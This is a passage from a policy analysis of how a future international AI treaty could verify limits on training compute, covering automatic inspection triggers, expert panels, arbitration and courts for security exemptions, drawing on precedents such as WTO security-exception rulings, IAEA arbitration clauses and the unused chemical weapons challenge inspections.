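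Another finding relevant to the trigger is that all ten clauses forbidding interference with a rival's own surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, are in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a larger AI treaty should protect such surveillance too, because states will probably do some of the monitoring of power and chips themselves.

Their proposed global network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteered. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares states' reports with its inspectors' findings and with open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. An AI secretariat could do the same, so that it would not send inspectors abroad because of one faulty sensor. Krawec also considers confidential inventories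 of a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, but rates them as hard to introduce for now because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

An automatic inspection is less insulting than one requested by a rival. The secretariat could tell the home country that a reading had passed an agreed limit, without any government accusing it of cheating. Small countries would benefit most, because they could see a suspicious site inspected without offending a powerful neighbour.

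### Where to set the trigger

The obvious trigger would not work for the defence hall. It would send inspectors whenever more than, say, 5% of a site's chips were missing from the records. But the treaty permits chips in a designated hall to be missing, so if the home country has designated this one, it could set off the trigger every day. If the secretariat ignored the trigger for designated halls, the rival would lose it in the places where it most wanted one.

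The trigger would have to use data still reported from a protected hall, most likely its power use. The Lowy Institute points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computation. Such patterns would not prove that training was taking place, so there would be false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not propose a threshold or estimate an error rate, and they list calibrating the triggers among the work still to do.

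To see why the error rate matters, suppose the network monitors 1,000 halls, two of which carry out a forbidden run in any three-month period. The table compares a sensitive trigger with a cautious one.

| In each three-month period | Sensitive trigger | Cautious trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden runs it catches | 90% | 50% |
| Share of innocent halls it flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct alarms, on average | 1.8 | 1 |
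| False alarms, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 15% | 50% |

The sensitive trigger falsely flags only one in a hundred compliant halls, but most of its alarms are false because nearly all halls are compliant. It would produce about 40 false alarms a year. If half of them were at American sites, they would use up all 20 challenge inspections that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires a country to accept each year. The cautious trigger would avoid most of these false alarms but miss half of the violations.

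Which is better is a political choice, like the one between seven test-ban inspections and three, and no engineer can settle it. Governments could set an acceptable rate of false alarms and leave the technical staff to adjust the trigger to match it. Governments would then at least argue about the rate before a particular site was under suspicion.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the staff would have to keep revising the trigger. If every council member had a veto, any one of them could keep an outdated trigger in place. A developer who wanted to cheat could also learn from a published trigger what to avoid. If a run on 30,000 chips would set it off but a run on 15,000 would not, the developer could use half the hall's chips and take about 193 days instead of 96. Keeping the settings secret would make this harder, but then governments could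 not check that the staff applied the same settings to everyone.

### Finding the experts and getting them inside

Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Money is not really an obstacle for a small panel. Five experts paid $3 million each would cost $15 million a year, while the chips in the defence hall would cost more than $900 million at the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100s. A permanent staff of 100 paid $500,000 each would cost at least $50 million a year, which major powers could also afford.

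Independent experts are harder to find. The engineers who would best recognize a hidden training run have mostly worked for the companies that might be hiding one, and many will want to work there again. Experts from countries without leading laboratories would have fewer conflicts of interest, but probably also less recent experience. A treaty could bar panel members from working for AI companies for some years after they serve, but they would then expect higher pay and fewer people would be willing to join.

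The most serious objection is that neither a panel nor a trigger can force a state to admit inspectors. After India withdrew, Lino announced that he was prepared to decide without another site visit. He could do so because he had already seen both plants and India had filed its arguments about their designs. A panel that the home country turned away on the first day would have the chip inventory and any power data collected outside the building, but no workload logs. With only that evidence, an honest panel would have to answer that it could not tell.

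The treaty would have to attach a consequence to that answer, or a state could defeat the panel by refusing to cooperate. One possible consequence is in the institute's website draft, which requires chips to be switched off when nobody can check them adequately. But a home country facing that order would argue that its refusal was lawful because the treaty's security clause covered the hall, and a panel of engineers has no particular competence to decide whether it does.

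## The case for arbitration or a court

Judges and arbitrators have that competence. Whether a security clause covers the defence hall depends on what the clause means and whether the facts fit it, and courts routinely decide such questions. Supporters of judicial review argue that a state invoking a security exception is making an ordinary legal claim that a rule permits its conduct, and that independent judges can check this claim without deciding how much computing power the defence ministry should have.

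Governments disagree about whether judges could stay out of defence policy. Most of the evidence comes from trade law, which has had a security exception since 1947.

### Ukraine's trade case against Russia

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or military supplies, or be taken during a war or another "emergency in international relations".

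In September 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was obstructing its exports to Central Asia. Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and had banned some of them from crossing its territory at all. Russia replied that, under Article XXI, a WTO panel (which works like a court of first instance) could not rule on these measures. The United States, a third party to the case, agreed and called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal test exists for judging what a country considers essential to its security.

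The panel in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the list of three circumstances would limit nothing if the words "which it considers" were read so broadly that a state could decide for itself whether one of them existed. It also reasoned that whether a war or an emergency is under way is a fact that judges can establish. The panel noted that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, answers legal questions even when the dispute around them is political.

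The panel then checked Russia's claim. UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions showed that an emergency had existed since 2014, and Russia had adopted all the measures after it began. Next, the panel asked whether Russia had described its security interests well enough to show they were genuine. A state may define those interests itself, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more the state has to explain. Finally, the panel found the measures closely enough connected to the emergency that Russia could plausibly have adopted them for its security, and it left Russia to judge whether they were necessary.

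Russia won while disclosing very little. Its lawyers said they had information they could not reveal. Instead they asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border, refugees and sanctions, and pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own reports about Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" and declined to say who was responsible for the emergency. It had tested a security claim about an armed conflict without seeing any secrets or assessing Russia's defence policy.

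That case was fairly easy, though, because the conflict was public knowledge, whereas nobody outside the home country can confirm what the defence hall is for.

### How closely judges can look

A court's standard of review is how closely it checks a state's claim. At one extreme, the court does not review the claim at all. In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to agree that a panel faced with a security claim should only "note the invocation", according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Under the proposal, each country would also decide for itself whether one of the listed circumstances was present, which would reverse the Russian ruling.

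A court can instead ask only whether the state is acting in good faith. This test catches a government that is plainly using the clause to escape its obligations, but motives are hard to prove. The panel in the Russian case made the duty more concrete by asking whether the measures could plausibly protect the interest Russia had described, but that test is still easy to pass. A state can fail before reaching it if the facts do not fit any circumstance on the list.

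In 2022, a WTO panel rejected the United States' security defence of its 25% duties on steel and 10% duties on aluminium. The United States had argued that an over-supply of steel was an emergency in international relations. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the panel accepted that a state has broad discretion over what is necessary, but held that one of the circumstances listed in the exception must actually exist. The panel, ruling on a complaint by China, found no war or other emergency, so the exception did not justify the duties (WTO, 2022).

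The strictest standard is full proof of necessity, which the European Union's Court of Justice applied to Austria in 2018. Austria had given passport-printing contracts to its former national printing office without inviting other bids, and said its security required this. Sanchez-Graells, in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control?*, explains that Austria had to prove that a competitive tender could not have protected its interests. Austria failed to prove this because, as the court pointed out, it could have vetted other printers and bound them to secrecy. A need for confidentiality did not by itself justify ignoring the rules.

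The table applies these standards to two designations that would each keep inspectors out completely. One covers only the defence hall, and the other covers the whole data centre, including the commercial chips.

| Standard | What the judges ask | Defence hall only | Whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Has the state invoked the clause? | Stands | Stands |
| Good faith | Is the state using the clause to escape its obligations? | Stands | Fails if the judges can infer a bad motive |
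| Plausibility | Could keeping inspectors out protect the interest it describes? | Probably stands | Probably fails for the commercial chips |
| Full necessity | Would a less intrusive measure protect that interest? | Probably fails | Fails |

The claim to exempt the hall would probably fail the strictest test, because the home country could let inspectors examine a few racks or hand over sealed logs instead. To win under that test, the country would have to explain why each alternative was too dangerous, and judges would have to assess the explanation. They would then be deciding how much risk to its military secrets a country must accept, which they promised not to do. The plausibility test requires much less secret evidence, but it also gives the rival much less protection.

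### The defence hall in front of a tribunal

Suppose the AI treaty lets a state restrict access to a facility if it considers this necessary for its essential security interests, but only if the facility was already working for its armed forces or intelligence services before anyone asked to inspect it. The second condition matters most, because a tribunal can check it without trusting the state's opinion. The tribunal would ask when the defence contract began, who signed it and which chips it covered, but would not need to know what the models were for.

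The home country would then have to describe the interest at stake. It might plausibly say that physical access would reveal which military systems the hall supports, and the tribunal would then uphold a ban on foreigners walking between the racks. If the home country also refused to say how many chips the hall contained, the tribunal might reasonably object, since the treaty's inventory already lists the chips. Sealed workload logs would be harder to judge. Releasing them could expose the ministry's work, but if a neutral expert read them inside the country and reported only whether a forbidden run had taken place, the home country would struggle to name any secret this revealed.

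A plausibility test would not detect the scheme in which the developer moves an undeclared commercial run into the hall. The contract is real and the ministry's work is secret, so the designation would stand. But the tribunal could treat the ban on entry and the refusal to provide logs separately, upholding the ban and sending the logs to an expert panel. If it could only accept or reject the whole designation, it would probably accept it, and nobody would find the run.

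Negotiators would have to choose carefully which words to copy from trade law. Article XXI also lets a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. No list of circumstances limits that provision, and Russia cited it when it refused to explain itself further. This may not matter much in a trade agreement, because most of the obligations concern tariffs and goods. But an inspection consists almost entirely of gathering information, so the same provision in an AI treaty could cancel the right to inspect.

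WTO rulings also offer no guidance on supplying a military establishment, the circumstance closest to the defence hall. *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, notes that every WTO dispute over the exception so far has concerned only war or another emergency.

### Tribunals that disagree

Investment treaties let foreign companies take governments to arbitration, where the outcome can depend heavily on who the arbitrators are. India cancelled a lease of satellite spectrum to a company called Devas, citing national security, and two groups of investors brought claims. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a law firm's survey of such disputes, reports that one tribunal rejected India's security defence. The other accepted it in part, finding that security concerns had motivated 60% of the decision, and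 reduced the damages accordingly.

The investors relied on different treaties, so the tribunals were interpreting different texts. Even so, two rival governments would find it hard to accept a system in which one tribunal could rule a decision lawful and another could rule the same decision unlawful. A standing court, or a small permanent list of arbitrators who followed earlier rulings, would make such conflicts less likely. The 60% finding suggests that, at mixed sites, a tribunal could protect the part of a building used for military work and open the rest to inspection. It is harder to see how a tribunal could divide an inspection this way if military and other work ran on the same chips.

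More such cases are pending or threatened. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei is seeking damages from Sweden for excluding it from the country's 5G network. Sweden asked the arbitrators to hear part of the case separately, but they refused because its objections were too closely tied to the main dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). A tribunal hearing an AI inspection dispute could face the same difficulty if it tried to rule on the security clause first. White & Case also list threatened claims by the Chinese surveillance camera maker Hikvision against Canada, and by the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia against the Netherlands.

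Tribunals are not always hostile to governments in these cases. In 2020, one ruling on a Canadian telecoms investment deferred considerably to Canada's view of its own security. But investors mostly want money, which a state can pay while keeping its policy. A rival state in an AI inspection dispute wants to know what happened inside the facility, and damages would not provide that information.

### Arbitration clauses that nobody has used

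Arms control agreements already contain arbitration clauses. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which sets out the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, includes one. Under paragraphs 20 to 22, a state and the agency first consult about any question of interpretation or application, and the state can ask the agency's board to discuss it. If that doesn't settle the dispute, either side can take it to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If either side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, the ICJ's president can appoint one, so a state cannot block the case by refusing to take part. The tribunal's decisions are binding.

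Paragraph 77 applies this procedure to disagreements about whether inspectors need access beyond their routine visits, much like the dispute over the defence hall. If the matter is urgent, the board can demand action from the state without waiting for the arbitrators.

The clause does not cover disputes about whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) recounts that the negotiators considered including them but decided against it because they did not want to weaken the board. Arbitrators therefore cannot review a board finding that the agency is unable to verify that all nuclear material is accounted for. A state's refusal to open a building can easily lead to such a finding, and the arbitrators can then no longer decide the dispute. When North Korea refused a special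 inspection in 1993, its case went to the UN Security Council.

Neither the agency nor any state has ever used the arbitration clause. In Fisher and Mayhew's view, both prefer to negotiate, and a request for arbitration would be intensely political. Losing would damage the agency's credibility with every other state it inspects. Fisher and Mayhew still think arbitration might suit some disputes, such as a state's long campaign to hinder inspectors when diversion isn't suspected.

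Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, and they can go to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The convention's council or its conference of parties can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, with permission from the UN General Assembly. No chemical weapons dispute appears to have reached the court by either route.

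In the defence hall case, the chemical clause would be useless if the home country withheld its consent. The IAEA's clause would work better, but it covers disputes between a state and the agency, so the rival could not start a case itself. An AI treaty would have to let either government begin arbitration without the other's agreement. Each government would choose an arbitrator likely to be sympathetic, so the third arbitrator, who chairs the panel, would probably decide most cases. The choice of chair would therefore deserve at least as much attention as the standard of review.

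### Hearing a case in secret

A government that refuses to show inspectors a defence contract is unlikely to disclose it in open court. The EU's founding treaties address this by having the Court of Justice rule in private when a member state is suspected of misusing its security exemptions. Article 346 protects a member state's essential security interests, and Article 347 covers emergencies such as war and serious internal disturbances. Under *Article 348* (EUR-Lex), another member state or the European Commission, the EU's executive, can go directly to the court if it suspects "improper use" of either article.

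The Commission tried this in 1994, when the articles had different numbers, after Greece imposed an embargo on neighbouring Macedonia. *Order of the Court in Case C-120/94 R* (Vanhamme, 1994) explains that Greece objected to the new country's name and to its use of a symbol that Greeks regard as their own. The court refused to suspend the embargo while it considered the case. An advocate general, who advises the court, later sided with Greece, and the Commission withdrew its complaint before the judges ruled.

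Judges may also be reluctant to rule on such cases. Stefanou and Xanthaki (1995), in *Article 224 of the Treaty of Rome*, counted only eight cases since 1961 in which anyone had mentioned the emergency clause, and found that the court had repeatedly avoided interpreting it. They expected critics to accuse the EU of bias whichever way the Greek case went. A tribunal ruling between the United States and China would face the same accusation from much larger countries.

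Private hearings keep secrets from the public but not from the other side. To keep them from the other side too, the judges would have to read evidence that one party could not see. The EU's General Court has had such a procedure since 2015. EU Law Analysis (2018) objects that it can leave a person with no idea of the case against them, when fairness requires that they be told at least the gist. *Closed evidence in EU courts* similarly concludes that withholding even the essence of the evidence breaches European human rights law.

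That objection has less force between governments. A rival that loses the case does not go to prison or lose its property, though it does lose an inspection that might matter a great deal to its safety. It could also receive a gist, for instance that the hall has done work for the ministry since a given date and that physical access would reveal the type of work. The same rule could protect the rival's own evidence, since the rival may have an informant to hide. But if each side can submit material that the other never sees, neither can correct the other's mistakes, and the judges may have to choose between two accounts that nobody has properly challenged.

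Protecting secret documents would also be harder than in Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union has written security rules for handling them, and the EU already has shared classification levels, from "restricted" to "top secret". The United States and China have no shared classifications, and each would expect the other to try to read the tribunal's files. Like the experts on a technical panel, the judges would probably have to work in the country that owned the documents.

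### Delay and interim orders

Ukraine's case took about two and a half years, from its request for consultations to the panel's final report. The defence hall could have completed nine forbidden runs in that time. The WTO appointed the panel's members nearly nine months into the case, and a standing tribunal would have saved much of that period. The panel also had to deal with several other claims and a long argument about which measures Ukraine had properly challenged. A tribunal that had to interpret only one clause and consider only one building could work to a much shorter deadline, although governments that expect to lose tend to raise new procedural objections.

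Interim measures can protect the rival while the case is pending. The most useful would be an order to preserve the hall's workload logs and seal a copy inside the country. This would reveal nothing, so the home country would have little reason to refuse unless it had something to hide. An order to stop the computers would do more to prevent a violation, but it could interrupt real military work. The judges would need to know what that work was to decide whether the harm was acceptable, so they would again be judging defence policy, this time before hearing the case.

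The refusal to suspend the Greek embargo suggests that judges may be reluctant to interfere early in a case. A treaty could avoid relying on them by making preservation automatic whenever a state disputes a designation. The tribunal would then only have to decide whether to order anything more.

### When the loser refuses to comply

The steel cases give the best reason to doubt that a court would work. In December 2022, on the day the panels published their reports, the Office of the US Trade Representative rejected them and said the WTO could not review questions of national security (USTR 2022). In January 2023, the American ambassador to the WTO gave notice of an appeal against the ruling in Norway's parallel case over the steel and aluminium duties (Pagán 2023).

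The appeal went to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments. According to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, from the law firm Wiley, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely and meant that Washington did not have to change its duties. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States is still blocking appointments. It does not reserve the tactic for security disputes. Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026) recounts that the United States appealed to the empty body again in 2026, after losing a case about clean energy subsidies.

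An AI treaty could close this loophole by making the first ruling final, but it could not make a great power obey. In its March 2026 proposal, the United States called litigation over essential security "futile", because no government would withdraw a measure it thought its security required. The United States has done much to make that prediction come true, but it may well be right about how it would treat an order to open a defence hall. India reacted in much the same way to the rulings on its dams.

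A ruling can still matter to a state that ignores it. Without one, allies of the home country could say that the law was unclear, and the rival might look like the aggressor if it responded with sanctions or left the treaty. If an independent tribunal had found the designation invalid, the allies' claim would be weaker and the rival's response would be easier to justify. How much this would restrain the United States or China is uncertain, but it would probably have more influence on the smaller countries whose cooperation both want.

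American officials have themselves suggested a remedy that would leave the security measure in place. Pagán invited Norway to bring a "non-violation" complaint, in which a country argues that a measure has deprived it of benefits it expected from the treaty, even if the measure is lawful. In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed making this the normal route in security disputes. Judges would help decide what the affected country should get in return for the benefits it lost. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog points out that it is not clear whether the Trump administration agrees.

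Under the same approach for AI, the defence hall would keep its designation, and a tribunal would decide what the home country owed its rival. The tribunal could order closer monitoring of the 70,000 commercial chips, or lower the number of chips that the home country may keep in protected halls. It should not compensate the rival by letting it close 30,000 chips of its own. One tariff can offset another, but a second uninspected hall would add to the danger the treaty is meant to reduce. A government that would never let foreign judges open its defence sites might accept closer monitoring or a lower limit because it could keep every secret in the hall, but the rival would still not know what the 30,000 chips there were doing.

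## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

Apart from automatic triggers, every way of disputing a designation needs a government willing to complain. If the rival never asks to see the defence hall, it hardly matters whether a council, a panel or a court would rule on the request. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

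### Nearly thirty years without a request

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) records that the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections since 1997, none of them a challenge inspection. No government had used the convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either, although negotiators had spent a lot of time on both procedures. No state appears to have made a request since.

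When the negotiations ended in 1992, some people expected at least three or four challenge inspection requests a year in the treaty's early years, Mathews (2006) recalls in *The First Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Governments have accused each other of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, according to Greengarden. In January 2002 John Bolton told other governments that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to resolve such a concern. At a conference to review the convention in 2003, the American delegation repeated the charge against Iran and also accused Sudan. *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada 2006) recounts that Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of breaking the convention. The United States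 did not request a challenge inspection of either country.

Cuba had a similar opportunity to request an inspection but never did. Tucker notes that by 2002 it had accused the United States of breaking the convention at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Under an old agreement, the United States has "complete jurisdiction and control" over the base, so Asada concludes that Cuba could have requested an inspection on its own island. The United States would have had to admit the inspectors, and Cuba would have had to help them get there.

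The British case is more surprising because Britain had been one of the most vocal advocates of regular challenge inspections. In March 2018 attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government blamed Russia. Britain opened a criminal investigation, demanded an explanation from Moscow outside the treaty's clarification procedure, and asked the OPCW to confirm which agent the attackers had used. Trapp observes that British officials hinted that part of Russia's chemical weapons programme was undeclared but never formally raised this at the OPCW.

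Moscow regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic agents and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Russia could have demanded an inspection of a Ukrainian site instead. Russia also has to answer questions about its own conduct, and its envoy to the OPCW insists that it cooperates and answers on time, as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026).

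### Did the threat deter violations?

The most charitable explanation is that the threat of a challenge inspection deterred violations, so no state needed to request one. If that is right, we would expect most parties to be complying and most accusations to be mistaken.

There is some evidence that the possibility of a challenge inspection has made states more open about their chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2001) lists four countries that had declared stockpiles under the treaty: the United States, Russia, India and South Korea. India and South Korea had denied for years that they had any. They may have had several reasons to admit it, but one could well have been that other members could now send inspectors. The American charges against Iran and Sudan are not evidence either way, because outsiders cannot tell without an inspection whether they were true.

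Syria is much harder to reconcile with deterrence. It joined the convention in September 2013, while the United States was threatening airstrikes. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack near Damascus had killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, but chemical attacks continued. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed 98% of them to the government.

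Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria's new authorities have destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs since President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, the first such destruction since 2014. Presumably Assad's government had withheld them. For eleven years, any other member could have sent inspectors to a Syrian building at 12 hours' notice, but this did not stop the government from hiding chemical weapons or using them.

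Syria is an extreme case, since it joined under threat and its government was fighting for survival. A state with less at stake might be easier to deter. But even that state has to believe that somebody will ask. Its chance of being caught is roughly

*r* × *d*,

where *r* is the chance that another government requests an inspection and *d* is the chance that inspectors then find the violation. Suppose inspectors would find an undeclared training run in the defence hall nine times out of ten, but the home country puts the chance of a request at 1%. The chance of getting caught is then 0.9%, and the punishment would have to be about 110 times the value of the new AI model to deter the run.

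The red-light rule makes a request very likely to lead to an inspection, but it doesn't make states more likely to request one. Each year without a request gives a potential violator another reason to think *r* is close to zero. The British government made much the same point when it argued that challenge inspections would deter better if they were "used, and seen to be used, regularly".

### What a request would cost the accuser

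The usual explanation is that a request exposes intelligence sources. Tucker suspected that this was why the United States never pursued its charge against Iran. The explanation is plausible because a request has to name a site, whereas a government can announce that Iran has a stockpile without revealing how it knows. If an Iranian official learned which building the Americans wanted to see, he or she might work out who had told them.

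If fear of revealing intelligence were the main obstacle, governments should request inspections when the evidence is public or when they have decided to reveal the location anyway. Both were true in Syria. Greengarden points out that victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks. These videos showed where bombs fell, not where the government stored them, so they would not have been enough to choose a site to inspect. But on 14 April 2018, a week after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three places that they said belonged to Syria's chemical weapons programme. They had plainly stopped worrying about revealing that they knew those locations. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist, asked why a government with intelligence good enough to choose targets had not requested an inspection first.

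Fear of retaliation is a more convincing reason for American restraint. Asada explains that a country facing an American request would probably respond by asking to inspect a site in the United States. That would be awkward, because Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal would breach it.

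The United States joined a convention that exempts no facility, then passed a domestic law that lets its president decide whether a facility is exempt on security grounds. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so which rule would prevail is untested, and the United States has an obvious interest in keeping it that way. A state that joined an AI treaty could pass a similar law, so negotiators should read the implementing laws as carefully as the treaty.

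Greengarden proposes that several governments request an inspection together, so that no single one attracts the retaliation, and expects the council to reject a baseless request made in revenge. Joint requests are a sensible idea, but it is doubtful that the council would reject a retaliatory request, because blocking any request takes 31 votes, whatever the motive behind it.

If fear of retaliation deters requests, governments with little to hide should be more willing to make them. Many of the convention's 193 members have no weapons laboratories or secret bases to hide from a foreign inspector, yet none of them has requested an inspection. However, those governments seldom have satellites or informants in other countries, so they tend to have no evidence to support a request. This may explain much of the lack of requests, since the states that do have evidence tend to have the most secrets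 of their own.

The last risk is that inspectors may **find nothing**. A violator could have moved its weapons, or the requesting state could have named the wrong building. Inspectors would then report that they had found no sign of a violation, and much of the public would conclude that the accused government was innocent. Asada thinks this risk weighed heavily with the US government, because a clean report would make it harder to justify sanctions or force. A state may therefore find an untested accusation more useful than one that an inspection has failed to confirm.

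The April 2018 strike does not fit this explanation well. One of the three targets was the research centre at Barzah, where Syria had delayed the OPCW's inspectors in 2017. The inspectors' two most recent visits had found no violations of the convention, but the United States and its allies still fired 76 missiles at the centre. A clean report evidently did not prevent them from using force, although it gave critics, including Greengarden, a good argument against the strike.

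### Allies, talks and the habit of consensus

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of requests to great-power protection. Russia did protect Syria, but it could not have stopped a challenge inspection there. Greengarden counted twelve council members, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the 2018 airstrikes. Blocking an inspection required 31 votes, so if none of the twelve voted to block it, the other 29 members could not have done so. A Cuban request to inspect Guantánamo would probably have gone ahead too. The council of 2002 included Algeria, China, Iran and Sudan, and it is hard to imagine the United States persuading 31 governments to block the inspection.

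The council's September 2013 decision on Syria, which was then joining, is an even better test. It required the OPCW to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Director-General could decline if the inspection seemed unwarranted, or the governments could settle the matter by consultation, but the council could not block the inspection. Trapp notes that this went further than an ordinary challenge inspection. No state used the procedure, so a hostile council cannot have been what held governments back.

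An ally can still make an inspection seem pointless. Russia, Syria's ally, could use its veto in the UN Security Council to block the harshest penalties whatever the inspectors found. It later had troops in Syria, some embedded in the Syrian army, which must have made any visit to a military site more dangerous and more political. But this doesn't explain why the United States did not request an inspection in Sudan in 2003, because Sudan had no comparable protector.

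Governments also **disagree about whether a state must consult before requesting an inspection**. The convention says that parties "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve doubts by consulting each other, and that this does not affect their right to request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultation before it can make a request. The European Union replies that the wording only encourages consultation. The drafters had changed "shall make every effort" to the weaker phrase, which supports the European reading.

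Asada also finds the European reading correct in law, but sees some merit in the other side's worries. India objected to making inspections a habit, and said that nobody could seriously treat "entering another's house" as "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". This view might explain why India has never requested an inspection, but not why Britain and the United States haven't, since neither thinks that consultation must come first. It would explain little about the other states either, because a government that wanted an inspection could hold the talks and then request one. Mathews reports that a number of states used the treaty's clarification procedures to settle their concerns, and none then requested an inspection.

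The organisation's habit of avoiding confrontation probably matters more than this legal argument. For about 15 years the council took nearly all its decisions by consensus, and one observer complained of a "culture of deferral". Trapp writes that the OPCW usually described failures to carry out the treaty as implementation problems to avoid creating political animosity. When it became clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, the council spent more than a year negotiating a response. The word "compliance" appeared only twice in the text, both times in the preamble.

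Trapp defends that decision, with good reason. Both countries had admitted to the chemical weapons they still had, were destroying them under inspection, and needed time more than criticism. But when an organisation avoids the word "non-compliance" even after a deadline has obviously passed, it is hard for any government to be the first to demand a challenge inspection.

### The teams created for Syria

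The remaining explanation is that governments found an easier option. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks in Syria and growing doubts about whether it had declared all its weapons. The convention had procedures for both problems, but according to Trapp, governments hesitated to use them because the political risks seemed too great and a failed first attempt might have damaged the procedures.

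The Director-General instead used the office's general authority to create two teams, with Syria's agreement. A Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether chemical attacks had taken place, and a Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in what Syria had declared. Neither was responsible for identifying the attackers. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to do that. After it began to blame Syrian forces, Russia vetoed the extension of its mandate. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, which led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team.

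The first two teams were attractive because no government had to make a request in its own name, choose a building or reveal its intelligence. The Fact-Finding Mission could take samples and interview victims without formally accusing Syria of anything. The OPCW sent the mission within five days of the Douma attack. Explosives, a hostile crowd and other dangers kept it out of the town for almost a week after it arrived in Syria, but it eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

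The disadvantage was that the rules came from the government under suspicion. The members had never negotiated terms of reference for either team, so both could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support. The members also had not agreed on how much proof a finding required, which left the results open to dispute. Syria and Russia objected to the mission's choice of witnesses and laboratories at Douma, and complained that some of its conclusions were only probable. They might have complained about a challenge inspection too, but the inspectors could have pointed to rules that both countries had accepted when they joined the convention.

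The two teams also left a gap where a challenge inspection would have been most useful. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated attacks, so it concentrated on the sites where chemicals had landed and the people they had injured. The Declaration Assessment Team looked into what Syria still had, but it relied heavily on answers from Syrian officials and made less and less progress. The 42 bombs suggest that some weapons survived both efforts, though a challenge inspection might also have missed them if no foreign government knew where they were.

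These teams help explain why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria after 2014, but not why no state requested one in the previous 17 years. During that period the United States accused Iran, and Cuba accused the United States. The only alternatives to a challenge inspection then were private talks and public speeches.

OPCW members eventually punished Syria's violation by taking away its vote, without ever requesting a challenge inspection. But the punishment took years to come, and Assad was no longer in power when the hidden bombs were destroyed. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026.

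Governments usually paid for the improvised Syrian missions through voluntary trust funds, which they can stop filling. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's regular budget is also at risk. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation is short of about €21 million, a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States has not paid what it owes. It may have to pause its work in Syria. A government that requested the first challenge inspection now would be turning to an organisation that can barely afford its existing work. An AI treaty would do well to set aside money for such inspections in advance.

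### Inspections without an accusation

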